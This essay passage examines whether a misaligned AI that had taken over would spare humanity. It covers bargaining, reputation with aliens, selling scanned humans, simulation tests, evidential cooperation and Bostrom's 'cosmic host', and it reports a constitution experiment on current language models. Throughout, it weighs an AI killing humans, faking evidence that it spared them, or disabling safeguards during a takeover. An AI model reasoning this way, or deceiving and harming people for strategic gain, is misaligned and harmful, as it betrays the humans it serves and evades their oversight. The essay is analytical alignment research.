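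An AI could prevent this by binding its future self. It might edit its goal to include human welfare and let humans check the result, but nobody can yet inspect a neural network's goals that reliably. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that, if the AI took over, would destroy resources it wanted. This would make a takeover less valuable, but an accident could be disastrous, and a patient AI might spend years looking for a way to disable the system.

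Shulman proposed building AIs whose demands humans could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. Developers would have to do the first before any bargaining began. Humans could give an AI that wants to maintain one museum nearly everything it wants, but they could not make a comparable offer to an AI that wants every galaxy it can reach.

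## Could uncertainty about aliens or simulators lead an AI to spare humans?

Humans can offer little to an AI that wants every galaxy, but the AI might still spare them because of what aliens or simulators could do. It can't rule out meeting a civilisation as strong as itself, so it might want a reputation for restraint, or want to sell humans to aliens who value them. It might also suspect that the world it has taken over is a simulated test whose operators reward good behaviour, or treat its own mercy as evidence of how similar AIs elsewhere will act. These reasons could apply even if the AI doesn't care about humans and no aliens or simulators exist, as long as the AI thinks they might.

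### A tiny chance against a tiny cost

The arguments assume that sparing Earth would take very little from the AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI with no concern for humans would not spare them. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that killing humans would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by about a month. By Ord's figure, that delay would lose it about 2 parts in 100 billion of the reachable universe.

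Let *c* be the cost of sparing humans, as a share of everything the AI hopes to gain, and let *R* be the size of a possible reward on the same scale. If p₊ is the chance that sparing humans earns the reward and p₋ is the chance that killing them earns an equally large one, sparing them is better when

(p₊ − p₋) × R > c

Suppose an AI must give up a billionth of everything it hopes for to spare humans, and sparing them has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a deal with aliens worth 1% of that total. The expected gain is then ten times the sacrifice. But if there is also a 0.95-in-a-million chance that killing humans would bring the same reward, the expected gain from sparing them falls to half the sacrifice, and the AI kills them. The same calculation applies to punishment if the loss the AI avoids is counted as the reward. The decision depends on how much likelier the reward is for sparing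 humans than for killing them, which may be much harder to estimate than the sacrifice.

The AI's patience also matters, because only an extremely patient AI would behave well for the sake of distant aliens. In the scenario from Hanson and colleagues with a 25% chance of meeting aliens within 488 million years, an AI that discounts future rewards by one part in a billion per year would value a reward at that date at 61% of an immediate one. At one part in a million per year, the figure falls to about 10^−212. Simulators could reward the AI much sooner, but a tiny chance of a reward still can't make up for what an impatient AI loses by delaying its expansion.

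### A reputation for restraint

Suppose an AI from Earth has spread across thousands of galaxies and meets an alien AI at the border. Both could gain by trading or by agreeing not to fight, but neither knows whether the other will keep its word. The alien AI might look for evidence in how the AI from Earth treated humans. In an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, Chakrabarti (2025) suggests that treating humans well would signal trustworthiness to aliens, and that even a small chance of meeting them makes this worthwhile. This policy is sometimes called preserving progenitors.

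The argument works only if the AI expects that it might meet someone strong enough to help or hurt it. These strangers must also be able to learn how the AI treated its creators, and take this as a guide to how it will treat them. Chakrabarti points out that aliens may already have picked up Earth's radio signals or be watching the planet now. They might then be able to tell the original human population from one that the AI recreated after wiping out the first.

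A signal usually persuades people because it requires a sacrifice, and sparing Earth would take very little of an AI's resources. Suppose half of all AIs are trustworthy and all of those spare their creators. If 99% of the untrustworthy ones do the same, a stranger who finds the creators alive should raise its estimate that the AI is trustworthy only from 50% to 50.3%. Sparing humans would therefore earn the AI almost no trust, but killing them could lose it all the trust it had, because a stranger who found them dead should conclude that the AI is untrustworthy. An AI that wanted to stand out would have to be more generous, for example by leaving humans the whole Solar System.

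The AI could also kill humans and fake evidence that it had spared them. It might keep a few thousand people to act happy in front of visitors, or invent the records of a happy civilisation. If aliens expect this, they will ignore such evidence, and an honest AI will have no reason to provide any. But an AI that fakes evidence could be caught. If it would then lose 1% of everything it hopes for, a one-in-10-million chance of being caught is enough to cancel out the benefit of killing humans to save a billionth of that total. An AI that can't predict how advanced its inspectors will be may find it simpler to keep the humans alive.

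Another objection is that superintelligences wouldn't need past conduct as evidence, because they might inspect each other's code or jointly build a third AI that both trust. But an AI that opens its code may reveal weaknesses, and a more advanced one might display a convincing but false mind, so past conduct would still be useful where inspection is unsafe. Even where inspection works, an alien AI loyal to its own creators might object to the killing of humans itself.

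Soares gives a reason why an AI might lose more by sparing humans than the resources they use. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them may be easier than protecting everything the AI owns against a rival. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that the guards would use little energy compared with the humans themselves. This seems right for an AI that already controls the Solar System, but a weaker one might not be able to rely on its guards.

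Chakrabarti also suggests that the AI should worry about its own distant copies and successors, whose goals may drift and which could one day spare or destroy it. If it spares its creators, the agents it creates may learn to do the same. But this only works if they follow its example, and an AI that could build successors so predictably might prefer to make them loyal directly.

### Selling humans to aliens

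Aliens might want humans for research, for a zoo or out of kindness, and might pay the AI for them. Soares doubts most arguments that an AI would spare humans but considers it plausible that one would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. One commenter asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want a human zoo, and suggested that there may be many alien civilisations, so a few of them could want one even if the average civilisation didn't.

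This argument assumes less about the AI than the argument from reputation does. It requires only a buyer who is within reach, wants humans in particular, and offers something the AI values more than the resources needed to keep them until the sale. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would presumably accept a few asteroids of iron in exchange.

However, a recording of a person may sell as well as a living one. A living population needs sunlight for as long as the AI waits for a customer, which could be hundreds of millions of years, while a recording needs only a few copies and occasional repairs. The AI would therefore have a reason to scan everyone and then use their bodies and their planet for something else. It would keep them alive only if it expected buyers to insist on humans who had never died, or if scanning people turned out to be harder than feeding them. Chakrabarti argues that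 restoring humanity later could take more resources than preserving it, and that restored humans would trust the AI less. But an AI that plans to sell humans has little need for their trust.

Buyers may also have strange purposes. In the comments on a later post about simulations, Soares argued that few of the possible bidders would be friendly to humanity, so people shouldn't expect whatever future they got to be pleasant.

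### Behaving well in case it is a test

An AI that has just taken over the world might be unsure whether it is in a simulation. If it is, the simulators may be watching to see what it does with the humans. This uncertainty gives the supposed simulators influence over the AI, even if they don't exist. The earliest version of this argument that Matolcsi (2024) could find for *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* came from Rolf Nelson in 2007. It later appeared briefly in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

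Matolcsi proposes a plan based on this idea. If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, it should spend a small part of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI will take over. To earn a reward, that AI must stop other dangerous AIs from appearing, leave the humans unharmed, and edit its own goals so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the humans outside the simulation reveal themselves and give it ten real planets; otherwise, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

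The order of these steps protects humans in the real world. A real AI that had edited its goals might later discover that nobody was testing it, but by then it would no longer want to harm humans. The plan therefore works only if AIs can reliably bind their later selves. Matolcsi recognises that this may be difficult and would let the AI take as long as it needed.

Let *q* be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is and costs it one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. It should spare them if

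10q > 1 − q

which means that *q* has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. Humanity could raise *q* by running more simulations. If civilisations like ours keep control of their AIs 10% of the time, and each success runs 100 simulated takeovers, there will be ten simulated takeovers for every 0.9 real ones. An AI that had just taken over would then have about a 92% chance of being in a simulation.

The bargain is even better with an AI that only wants to survive. In Matolcsi's version for such an AI, a simulated AI has at most a 25% chance of surviving if it harms humans and a 50% chance if it spares them, and it is certain to survive if it hands power to a successor loyal to humans. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance it is in a simulation, and that it would be safe in the real world whatever it did. Its overall chance of survival is then at most 62.5% if it harms humans, 75% if it spares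 them, and close to 100% if it hands over power, provided the successor protects it. A paperclip maximiser would never hand over power on these terms, because it would lose the rest of the universe.

### The argument over who pays

Matolcsi was replying to Soares, who had argued that decision theory would not lead an AI to treat humans well. Soares's argument was that a paperclip maximiser cooperates only when this gets it more paperclips, and humans who have lost control of their world have nothing to offer. They can't get half the universe by promising to use that half to simulate AIs, because they would always be offering less than they asked for. Matolcsi accepts these points, but in his plan the offer comes from humans in other worlds where things went well, who ask the AI for one planet and offer it ten in return.

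These other worlds might be branches of the quantum multiverse, since on one interpretation of quantum physics every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch. Soares objected that the surviving branches could be far too rare to pay. If humanity succeeds in a fraction *s* of the branches, each success has to offer more than

(1 − s) / s

planets to make up for the Earths that AIs give up in the others. At *s* = 10% this is nine planets, and at one in a million it is about a million, still far less than a galaxy. But if survival depended on 75 independent coin flips all coming up heads, the price would be about 4 × 10^22 planets, which is more than the number of stars in the reachable universe.

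Matolcsi and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, replied that nobody who works on AI safety should believe such a figure. Tiny random events decided whether any given researcher was born, so if one researcher's career lowers the chance of a takeover by one in 10 billion, random events several decades ago can change the outcome in at least one branch in 10 billion. Soares answered that the figure of 75 flips was for branches that split off at the last moment, when the people in them would still be nearly the same people. Branches that split off earlier include more survivors, but those survivors have many more lost worlds to care about and less reason to choose ours.

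Other species could help by joining a kind of insurance pool, in which every civilisation that keeps control of its AI contributes to rescuing some that lost control of theirs. Soares expects the required contributions to be large because the same difficulties would defeat many members at once. He compares humans who take credit for such a rescue to a child who watches a firefighter save someone and says they would have done the same.

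Soares had argued that simulators would have to guess which AIs really arise and would waste nearly all their effort on AIs that never exist anywhere, so a real AI could be confident that it was real. Matolcsi persuaded him that this objection was mistaken, because simulators could find a real alien species about to build an AI, hide from it and watch what the AI did. But Soares thought that hiding would then be pointless. Instead of hiding and then paying the AI two stars for giving its creators one, the watchers could openly buy the creators for one star and give them the other. On this view, the simulation argument becomes another case of selling humans to aliens, with the same doubts about who the buyers would be. Matolcsi still favours the simulations, because they might influence an AI that knew there were no friendly aliens within reach.

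Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that anyone today could commit future humans to the plan. Dai compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune on them. In Dai's view, even that much could matter to people who valued every galaxy. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that humans will keep their word, the ten planets are worth five to it, and *q* has to be above 1/6 instead of 1/11. Offering more planets could overcome doubts of this size.

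Simulators' wishes are harder to predict. They might reward an AI for ruthlessness because they want an effective weapon or enjoy a contest. A commenter on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, which proposes a similar test, objected that a powerful civilisation whose own AI is already under control has no reason to run one. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of humans would have the best reason to simulate this moment on Earth, and published the plan partly so that AIs would read it and take the possibility seriously. The argument about descendants gives some support to the idea that simulators would be friendly rather than ruthless, but how much is unclear, since an AI that conquered the universe could also simulate its own past.

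One commenter suggested that, after taking over, the AI could simulate many young AIs and reward those that ignored the humans, which would cancel the effect of the human simulations. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the rewards. Some humans would give up far more than a planet to save an Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not give up more than one planet to avoid losing one.

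### Mercy as evidence

An AI might also have a reason to be merciful even if it never met anyone and knew that its world was real. The idea comes from a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against her psychological twin. *Decisions are not about changing the world* takes this case from Yudkowsky and Soares's work on functional decision theory. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs again, each player gets 3,000 if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5,000 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. If the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability *m*, the agent should expect 3,000*m* from cooperating and 5,000 − 4,000*m* from defecting. If she treats her choice as evidence about the twin's, she should cooperate whenever *m* is above about 71%.

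Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) stresses that it requires no telepathy, because the players reach the same answer by applying the same logic to the same assumptions. Caspar Oesterheld extended the idea to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), cited in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents that reason alike but want different things. Each can do something for the others' goals while giving up little, and take its own choice to do so as evidence that the others are doing the same.

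A paperclip maximiser gains nothing directly if an AI in another galaxy spares its creators, so it would need some other reason to spare humans. Some civilisations may have kept control of their AIs and care about what happens to species like humans, and they could make paperclips in return, in places the AI will never reach. The AI may also encounter a stronger AI. If AIs that spare the weak are usually similar to one another, its own mercy is evidence that the stronger AI would spare it too.

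Suppose an AI must give up one planet to spare humans, and distant civilisations could together turn a million planets into paperclips, which the AI wants. If its decision to spare humans raises the probability that they do so by one in 100,000, it should expect to gain ten planets. This result depends on how strongly the AI's decision is correlated with theirs, which nobody knows how to measure. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that the case for superrationality is strong for identical agents but breaks down if they differ, or don't know that they are identical. Agents with different goals can also disagree about who should get most of the benefit, so the decision becomes a negotiation. A paperclip maximiser and a civilisation that loves humans have very different goals, and they would have to negotiate without communicating.

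Christiano thinks evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares says ECL has looked like "mumbojumbo" every time he has examined it closely. The disagreement is hard to resolve because Christiano's argument requires only a tiny effect, and neither of them has calculated how large the effect would be.

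### What each decision rule recommends

The AI's decision theory determines which of these reasons it can act on.

| Reason to spare humans | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Spares them if strangers might reward or punish it later | The same, but also asks what kind of AI its choice shows it to be | The same, but also asks what happens if all similar AIs follow its policy |
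| Sale | Keeps or records them if the expected price is above the cost | The same | The same |
| Simulation | Spares them if it may be the AI being tested | The same, and treats its choice as evidence of what its copies do | Chooses one policy for its real and simulated copies |
| Correlated choice | Ignores it | Spares them if mercy is good enough evidence of help elsewhere | Spares them if enough of the agents who could help share its procedure |

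A causal reasoner has the fewest reasons to spare humans, but the number of simulations may influence it strongly. Because it considers how likely it is to be in a simulation, a million simulations that offer ten planets each could persuade it more easily than one that offers ten million. A functional reasoner that cares about total paperclips would compare what it gains and loses by sparing humans across all the worlds, so it would value the two offers equally. Matolcsi prefers the million simulations because the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner of either kind. Soares considers it a mistake to rely on the AI having exactly the right flaw.

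An evidential reasoner could also decide to kill humans. If it believed that ruthless AIs usually win, destroying its creators would be welcome evidence that it was ruthless enough to win. This reason would be strange, but it has the same form as the argument for sparing humans.

Threats might not work on an AI that uses functional decision theory. If it refuses to give in to them, nobody gains by threatening it, so it may ignore simulators who threaten to punish disobedience. Matolcsi therefore wants every simulated AI, even one that harms humans, to be better off than if nobody had created it. That makes the plan an offer rather than a threat, although an AI that only wants to survive might see little difference between a threat and a 25% chance of survival.

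### Alive, stored or confined

The AI would choose whichever form of human survival earned it the most. Matolcsi would give it ten planets for leaving humans alone on Earth, with deductions for anyone it killed, but would still give it two if it killed everyone and ran good copies of their minds on a computer. The eight-planet difference is small compared with what the AI would lose by delaying. Ord's figure of three galaxies lost per year of delay works out to nearly 10,000 stars a second, so at one planet per star, eight planets would make up for less than a thousandth of a second. Matolcsi's answer is to scale the reward with the loss. Rival aliens might raise the loss from a year's delay to one part in 100 million of the AI's reachable resources, and he thinks humans would agree to give one part in 10 million, which would again be ten times the loss.

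Humans might also survive in a form that few would choose. Soares doesn't rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid that the AI has turned into a computer, but he expects any such future to begin with an event he would call death. Even humans who stayed on Earth could live for a billion years under a guard that never let them build anything powerful.

These incentives are weakest during the takeover, when most of the killing might happen. Even a few days' delay could matter to an AI racing a rival on Earth. If the delay lowered its chance of winning by one percentage point, sparing humans would mean giving up an expected 1% of everything the AI could win, which is 10 million times the billionth in the earlier example. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry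 might use weapons of mass destruction. One commenter on Soares's post, who gave some weight to these trade arguments, estimated about a 40% chance that a misaligned AI's takeover would kill more than half of all people and about a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%.

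## Are there norms among civilisations that an AI should follow?

An AI that spares humans in case a stronger civilisation might reward it has to guess what that civilisation wants. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that such civilisations may share norms, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions, and that a superintelligence from Earth should follow them. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, which might be galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods.

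Bostrom's manuscript is a tentative draft in note form, but its conclusion would change what counts as a successful AI. He writes that building a superintelligence that promotes only the welfare of life on Earth would be like selfishness, and that insisting human norms prevail no matter what would be like arrogance.

### Why a host might exist

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways one could. If our world is a simulation, somebody is running it. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics imply other universes, and many religions describe a being that would qualify. Humans might also build a superintelligence that later becomes part of a host. The argument doesn't require other advanced civilisations in the observable universe, and Bostrom considers it arguably unlikely that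 there are any.

Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, a 50% chance that the universe is large enough to contain a host, and a 10% chance that a god exists. If these possibilities are independent, the chance that at least one is true is

1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 64%

But these possible hosts are very different. A simulator could intervene on Earth at any time, while a civilisation beyond the edge of the observable universe may never be able to. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), a religious transhumanist's response to Bostrom, takes the host to be whatever functions as God. Defining the host broadly enough to include both God and a distant alien civilisation makes it more likely that a host exists, but less clear what an AI should do about it.

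The chance that we are in a simulation can depend on how we interpret quantum physics. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether anyone ever simulates our history, and that if they do, they run a million copies. If only one result of the toss happens, we would put the chance that we are simulated at about 50%. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen, in branches of equal weight, so simulated histories outweigh original ones by 500,000 to 1 and we are almost certainly in a simulation. But the average amount of simulation is the same on both views, and Bostrom points out that someone who simply adds up value across all branches may therefore have no reason to act differently.

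### Influence without control

The host may care about places it can't reach or chooses not to control. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees it, but choose not to out of respect for the child's freedom.

A host could still influence an AI it never contacts, as long as the AI cares about what happens in the host's territory. Suppose a civilisation in a distant galaxy predicts how an AI from Earth would behave, and makes paperclips only if it predicts that the AI will follow the norms. A paperclip maximiser that worked this out would have a reason to follow them. As with evidential cooperation, the AI has to value paperclips it will never see, and the civilisation has to predict the AI well enough.

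Members of the host might also care about an AI's conduct because it affects how other members treat them. One member may want the AI to keep its promises only because a second member is predicting the AI's behaviour and will treat the first member better if the AI keeps them. Bostrom thinks links like this could help members with very different goals to coordinate.

### How the host's members might come to agree

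Advanced civilisations may become more alike. Some philosophers have held that sufficiently enlightened people would converge on the same values. Societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might also settle into a few stable arrangements. Humans haven't converged much so far, but Bostrom considers this weak evidence against future convergence because technology is about to change conditions so much.

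He also raises the possibility that failed attempts to align AI nearly always err in the same direction. The host might then consist largely of misaligned AIs that agree with one another. They would be a strange source of moral guidance, although an AI might still be wise not to offend them.

Civilisations with different goals could also agree on particular rules. Two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Similarly, members of the host might support a norm against conflict even while they are in conflict with each other.

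### Prudence and morality

The prudential reason to respect the host's norms is that breaking them might bring worse consequences. Only an extremely patient AI would care about them if the host is far away, but they could come soon if the host is running a simulation that the AI is in.

Bostrom gives three moral reasons, which would apply even if nobody could reward or punish the AI:

- Cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is.
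- A newcomer may owe some deference to an existing order. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger who is strong enough to close it may still have a moral reason to leave it alone.
- The host may know better. If there are moral truths, a young species with a troubled history is unlikely to be the best judge of them.

The train example is less persuasive if the other passengers want something terrible. Deferring to them about a window is reasonable partly because an open window does little harm, but nobody knows whether following cosmic norms would also do little harm.

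A superintelligence would presumably notice any prudential reasons by itself, so its makers wouldn't need to build them in. Moral reasons are different, because an AI could understand them perfectly and not care. Bostrom adds that some prudential reasons may disappear as an AI learns more, for instance once it is sure it isn't in a simulation.

He therefore proposes that humans try to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates broadly and respects the host's norms. It could still use some of its resources for its own purposes, but it would not decide how much its own wishes should count. If 1,000 civilisations had one vote each, Earth would have 0.1% of the votes. If votes were proportional to energy use, Earth today would have about 3 votes for every 10^25 held by a civilisation that used all the light of a galaxy like ours.

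Humans would not necessarily do well under such a system. In an earlier manuscript, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), Bostrom suggested that we might also want the AI to cherish its parents and look after them in old age, and that even a little of this care might help a lot.

### Would the host want superintelligence soon?

Humans know little about cosmic norms and can barely affect what happens beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms more reliably and enforce them across many galaxies, so Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build one. An AI that fully shared the host's aims would pose little risk to the host, since it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host didn't want it to exist. A merely cooperative AI could still be a useful trading partner, but the host might prefer no AI at all to a quarrelsome one.

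The host would probably care little about delay for its own sake, since a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale. But about 60 million people die each year, and the host may care about them. A simulator might also care how a delay affects the resources its simulation uses. A delay could increase them if the simulation runs until someone builds superintelligence, but reduce them if it stops on a fixed date.

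Bostrom is more concerned that a delay could become permanent. A war or an engineered disease might destroy civilisation before it built superintelligence, or a government might use AI censorship and lie detectors to suppress dissent for ever. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban all advanced AI. The first pause ends by the time competitors catch up, while the second creates agencies and public attitudes that could prolong it.

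Even so, the host might not want humans to hurry. In the table's made-up example, the host values a friendly superintelligence at 1 and no superintelligence at 0. The last two columns show how it would rate each path if it valued an unfriendly superintelligence at 0 and at −1, respectively.

| Path | Chance superintelligence is ever built | Chance it is friendly to the host | Unfriendly worth 0 | Unfriendly worth −1 |
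|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | 0 |
| Short voluntary pause | 94% | 60% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Long global ban | 70% | 60% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The short pause is best whether an unfriendly AI merely wastes an opportunity or does real harm. The long ban is worse than no pause in the first case but better in the second. Bostrom says it is very unclear whether more time would produce an AI that the host liked better. He concludes only that, other things being equal, the host would dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that humans never build superintelligence.

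### A modest AI with any goal

The host may care less about what the AI wants than about how much it wants and whether it cooperates. Bostrom considers human values fairly satiable, because we would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with similar tastes that reached 100,000 galaxies, the smallest territory in Hanson and colleagues' estimates, could keep one and leave the rest for others. Its decision theory would matter too, because an AI that follows causal decision theory has no reason to cooperate with a host it will never meet.

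If misaligned AIs tend to have resource-hungry goals that conflict, the host has a reason to hope that humans solve alignment. If nearly all misaligned AIs have the same goal, and the host consists of such AIs, it might prefer that humans fail. But AIs can have goals that sound the same and still want different outcomes. For example, if every member of the host wants high rewards for itself, a new AI that wants high rewards for itself wouldn't help any of them.

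Bostrom suggests that making an AI satiable may be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. Such an AI might satisfy the host without protecting us. For example, an AI whose goal was to maintain one museum, and which traded honestly with aliens, could be a good cosmic citizen and still let humanity die out, unless the norms protect weaker beings.

### What has to be true

Before the host's norms could guide an AI, five things would have to be true, each of which builds on the ones before it:

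1. Advanced civilisations are rational in some sense that we would recognise.
2. At least some of them can coordinate over enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about the universe at large.
4. Those preferences give others a moral or prudential reason to comply.
5. A superintelligence can discover what they are.

If each of the five claims had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Even a 3% chance might justify a small sacrifice, but only if the AI knew which sacrifice the host wanted.

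The first claim is less obvious than it sounds. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution doesn't tend towards human-like intelligence. Octopuses have dexterous arms and dolphins are clever, but neither has developed technology such as radio telescopes, because neither needed it. Many organisms thrive by following simple rules that suit their surroundings, without modelling other minds. This is good evidence that intelligent aliens could be rare or strange, but weaker evidence about the host's members, since a civilisation that can influence whole galaxies has presumably learned to plan.

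A civilisation can plan well without wanting to influence others. It might stay at home, hide from predators or lie dormant until the universe is colder. John Smart has proposed that advanced civilisations avoid contacting younger ones because their messages would destroy valuable diversity among civilisations. If the silent civilisations greatly outnumber the host, its norms look more like the views of those that chose to communicate than a consensus among all civilisations.

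There may also be no host yet. If ours is among the first civilisations and nobody is simulating us, an AI from Earth would have no existing norms to follow, and its own behaviour might set the precedent.

### Contact, influence and correlated choice

On Earth, norms usually form between parties who meet repeatedly and can respond to each other. The speed of light makes this extremely slow between galaxies. The smallest territories in Hanson and colleagues' model are about 370 million light years across, so a complaint from the border takes 185 million years to reach the centre, and the reply takes just as long. Even if cosmic expansion didn't lengthen the journey, two neighbours could complete only about 27 such exchanges in 10 billion years.

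Outposts near the border could negotiate much faster, but they could only check what happened near them. A norm against seizing a neighbour's stars might therefore work well. A norm about how an AI treats the species that created it would be much harder to enforce if that species lived near the centre, because the AI's neighbours would see events there 185 million years late.

Stronger civilisations might instead influence weaker ones through fixed policies, such as offering technology to any neighbour that follows certain rules. Large powers on Earth have often found this cheaper than governing other countries directly. It could work despite long delays if the weaker side believed the policy would still apply millions of years later. But a rule that holds only because one side can impose it is closer to domination than to a norm. It would still be prudent for an AI to obey, but Bostrom's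 comparison with a considerate train passenger would no longer fit.

Correlated choice, the idea behind evidential cooperation, avoids the delays. It requires no inspection, so it could cover the treatment of creators. It is also the most speculative route, because minds with different origins may not reason similarly enough. The first claim in the list therefore matters most here. Civilisations that never meet have to rely on theory, because they can't learn what to expect from each other by experience as neighbours who trade at a border can.

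### Guessing at the content

An AI might try to infer the norms by asking what very different civilisations could all accept. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom guessed that we should avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, cooperate where everyone can gain, secure resources that the host's norms could later govern, and be modest and willing to listen. Other plausible norms are to keep an accurate picture of the world and to avoid irreversible mistakes.

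A reader commenting on *Acausal normalcy* argues that correlated cooperation implies a single best compromise between moral views, and that anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from trade. The reader tentatively suggests reducing suffering as the most cooperative aim, because hardly any moral philosophy opposes it. But these philosophies all come from humans, so they are little evidence of what aliens would accept.

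Guesses about these norms can also conflict. An AI that takes control of an empty galaxy may be securing resources for the common good, or it may be trespassing on a galaxy that a quiet civilisation wanted to leave untouched. Both views fit what astronomers can see. More intelligence alone wouldn't settle the question, because the AI would need evidence about who is out there.

### Constitutions for language models

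*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, from early 2026, reports an experimenter's tests of how existing models respond to the idea of a cosmic host. No one can run such tests on a superintelligence. In the title, ECL is evidential cooperation in large worlds, ASI is artificial superintelligence, and a constitution is a document of principles meant to guide an AI's behaviour.

The experimenter started with 37 clauses based on the principles that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published for its models. Language models playing six delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a spokesman for the cosmic host, proposed amendments to each clause. Another model combined the amendments into two constitutions, one for an AI that was 10% confident that the host and its norms exist and one for an AI that was 90% confident.

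The experimenter then gave models 30 moral dilemmas, which language models had written using ideas from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. For each dilemma, the model chose an answer that favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering, or the host's preferences. Each model answered with and without a constitution in its prompt, usually in three runs.

| Model | Leaning without a constitution | Change in answers favouring the host with the 90% constitution |
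|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Strongly towards reducing suffering | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strongly towards human welfare | +4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Towards human welfare, less strongly | +3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Most open to the host among the leading commercial models, at 18% | +17 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less open to the host than Gemini 3 Pro | +12 points |

With 30 dilemmas, a 17-point change is about five dilemmas and a change of 3 or 4 points is only one, so the small differences could easily be noise. Even Gemini 3 Pro ranked the host's answer last more often than not, 66% of the time without a constitution and 53% with the 90% version. The 10% constitution reduced the share of its answers favouring the host by 15 points, to about 3%.

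Claude Opus 4.5 did respond to the 90% constitution, but mostly by favouring the reduction of suffering. Such answers rose by 15 points, while those favouring human welfare fell by 18. The constitution included a rule that preventing severe suffering takes priority over everything else. In one dilemma, trillions of simulated beings were suffering for the sake of a cosmic project. Several models favoured the project without a constitution and opposed it with the 90% version, citing that rule.

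To test whether Gemini was following the reasoning or just reacting to talk of aliens, the experimenter wrote another constitution that didn't mention aliens, simulations or human welfare. It mainly advised choosing as if setting a policy for all similar agents. Compared with having no constitution, this raised answers favouring the host by 25 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than the cosmic version did. This suggests that the reasoning mattered, but the new constitution also left out the rule about suffering, which may account for some of the increase.

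A second check used questions based on Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that it contains the million. A causal reasoner takes both, because the choice can't change what is already inside. With the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points towards evidential answers, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12 and GPT-5.1 moved 6. One version of OLMo 3.1, a smaller open model, moved towards causal answers even though it had favoured the host more often in the dilemmas. It may have been responding to the cosmic language rather than the argument.

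Conversations between models are another reason for caution. In two discussions of the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the document expressed 90% confidence in the host, and in one it accused the other models of hallucinating when they quoted the actual text. The experimenter could not reproduce this later. In a separate debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, one had instructions to be slightly more sympathetic to the host than the other, but it gave up that position after just over twenty turns.

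These tests can show how a document in the prompt changes a model's stated choices. The models' leanings differ, probably because their developers trained them differently, and Gemini's shift between versions 3 and 3.1 suggests that such leanings can change within months. The tests provide no evidence that a host exists. They are also a poor guide to what a superintelligence would conclude, because the models had no new information about other civilisations and chose between answers that other language models had written.

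The experimenter suggests giving Gemini a constitution of the same length and structure but with its decision theory subtly scrambled. If Gemini moved just as far towards the host, the explanation based on reasoning would be wrong. A harder test would look for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to evidential reasoning and check whether strengthening it makes a model favour the host. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, describes early work of this kind on Qwen3-32B, an open model. It also describes games that test whether a constitution changes what models do as well as what they say.

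## What should humans do differently if the cosmic future matters most?

A patient AI would wait centuries to improve its odds slightly, and the same reasoning applies to the people deciding when to build one. Bostrom used this reasoning in 2003 to conclude that safety matters more than speed if most of the value lies in the far future.

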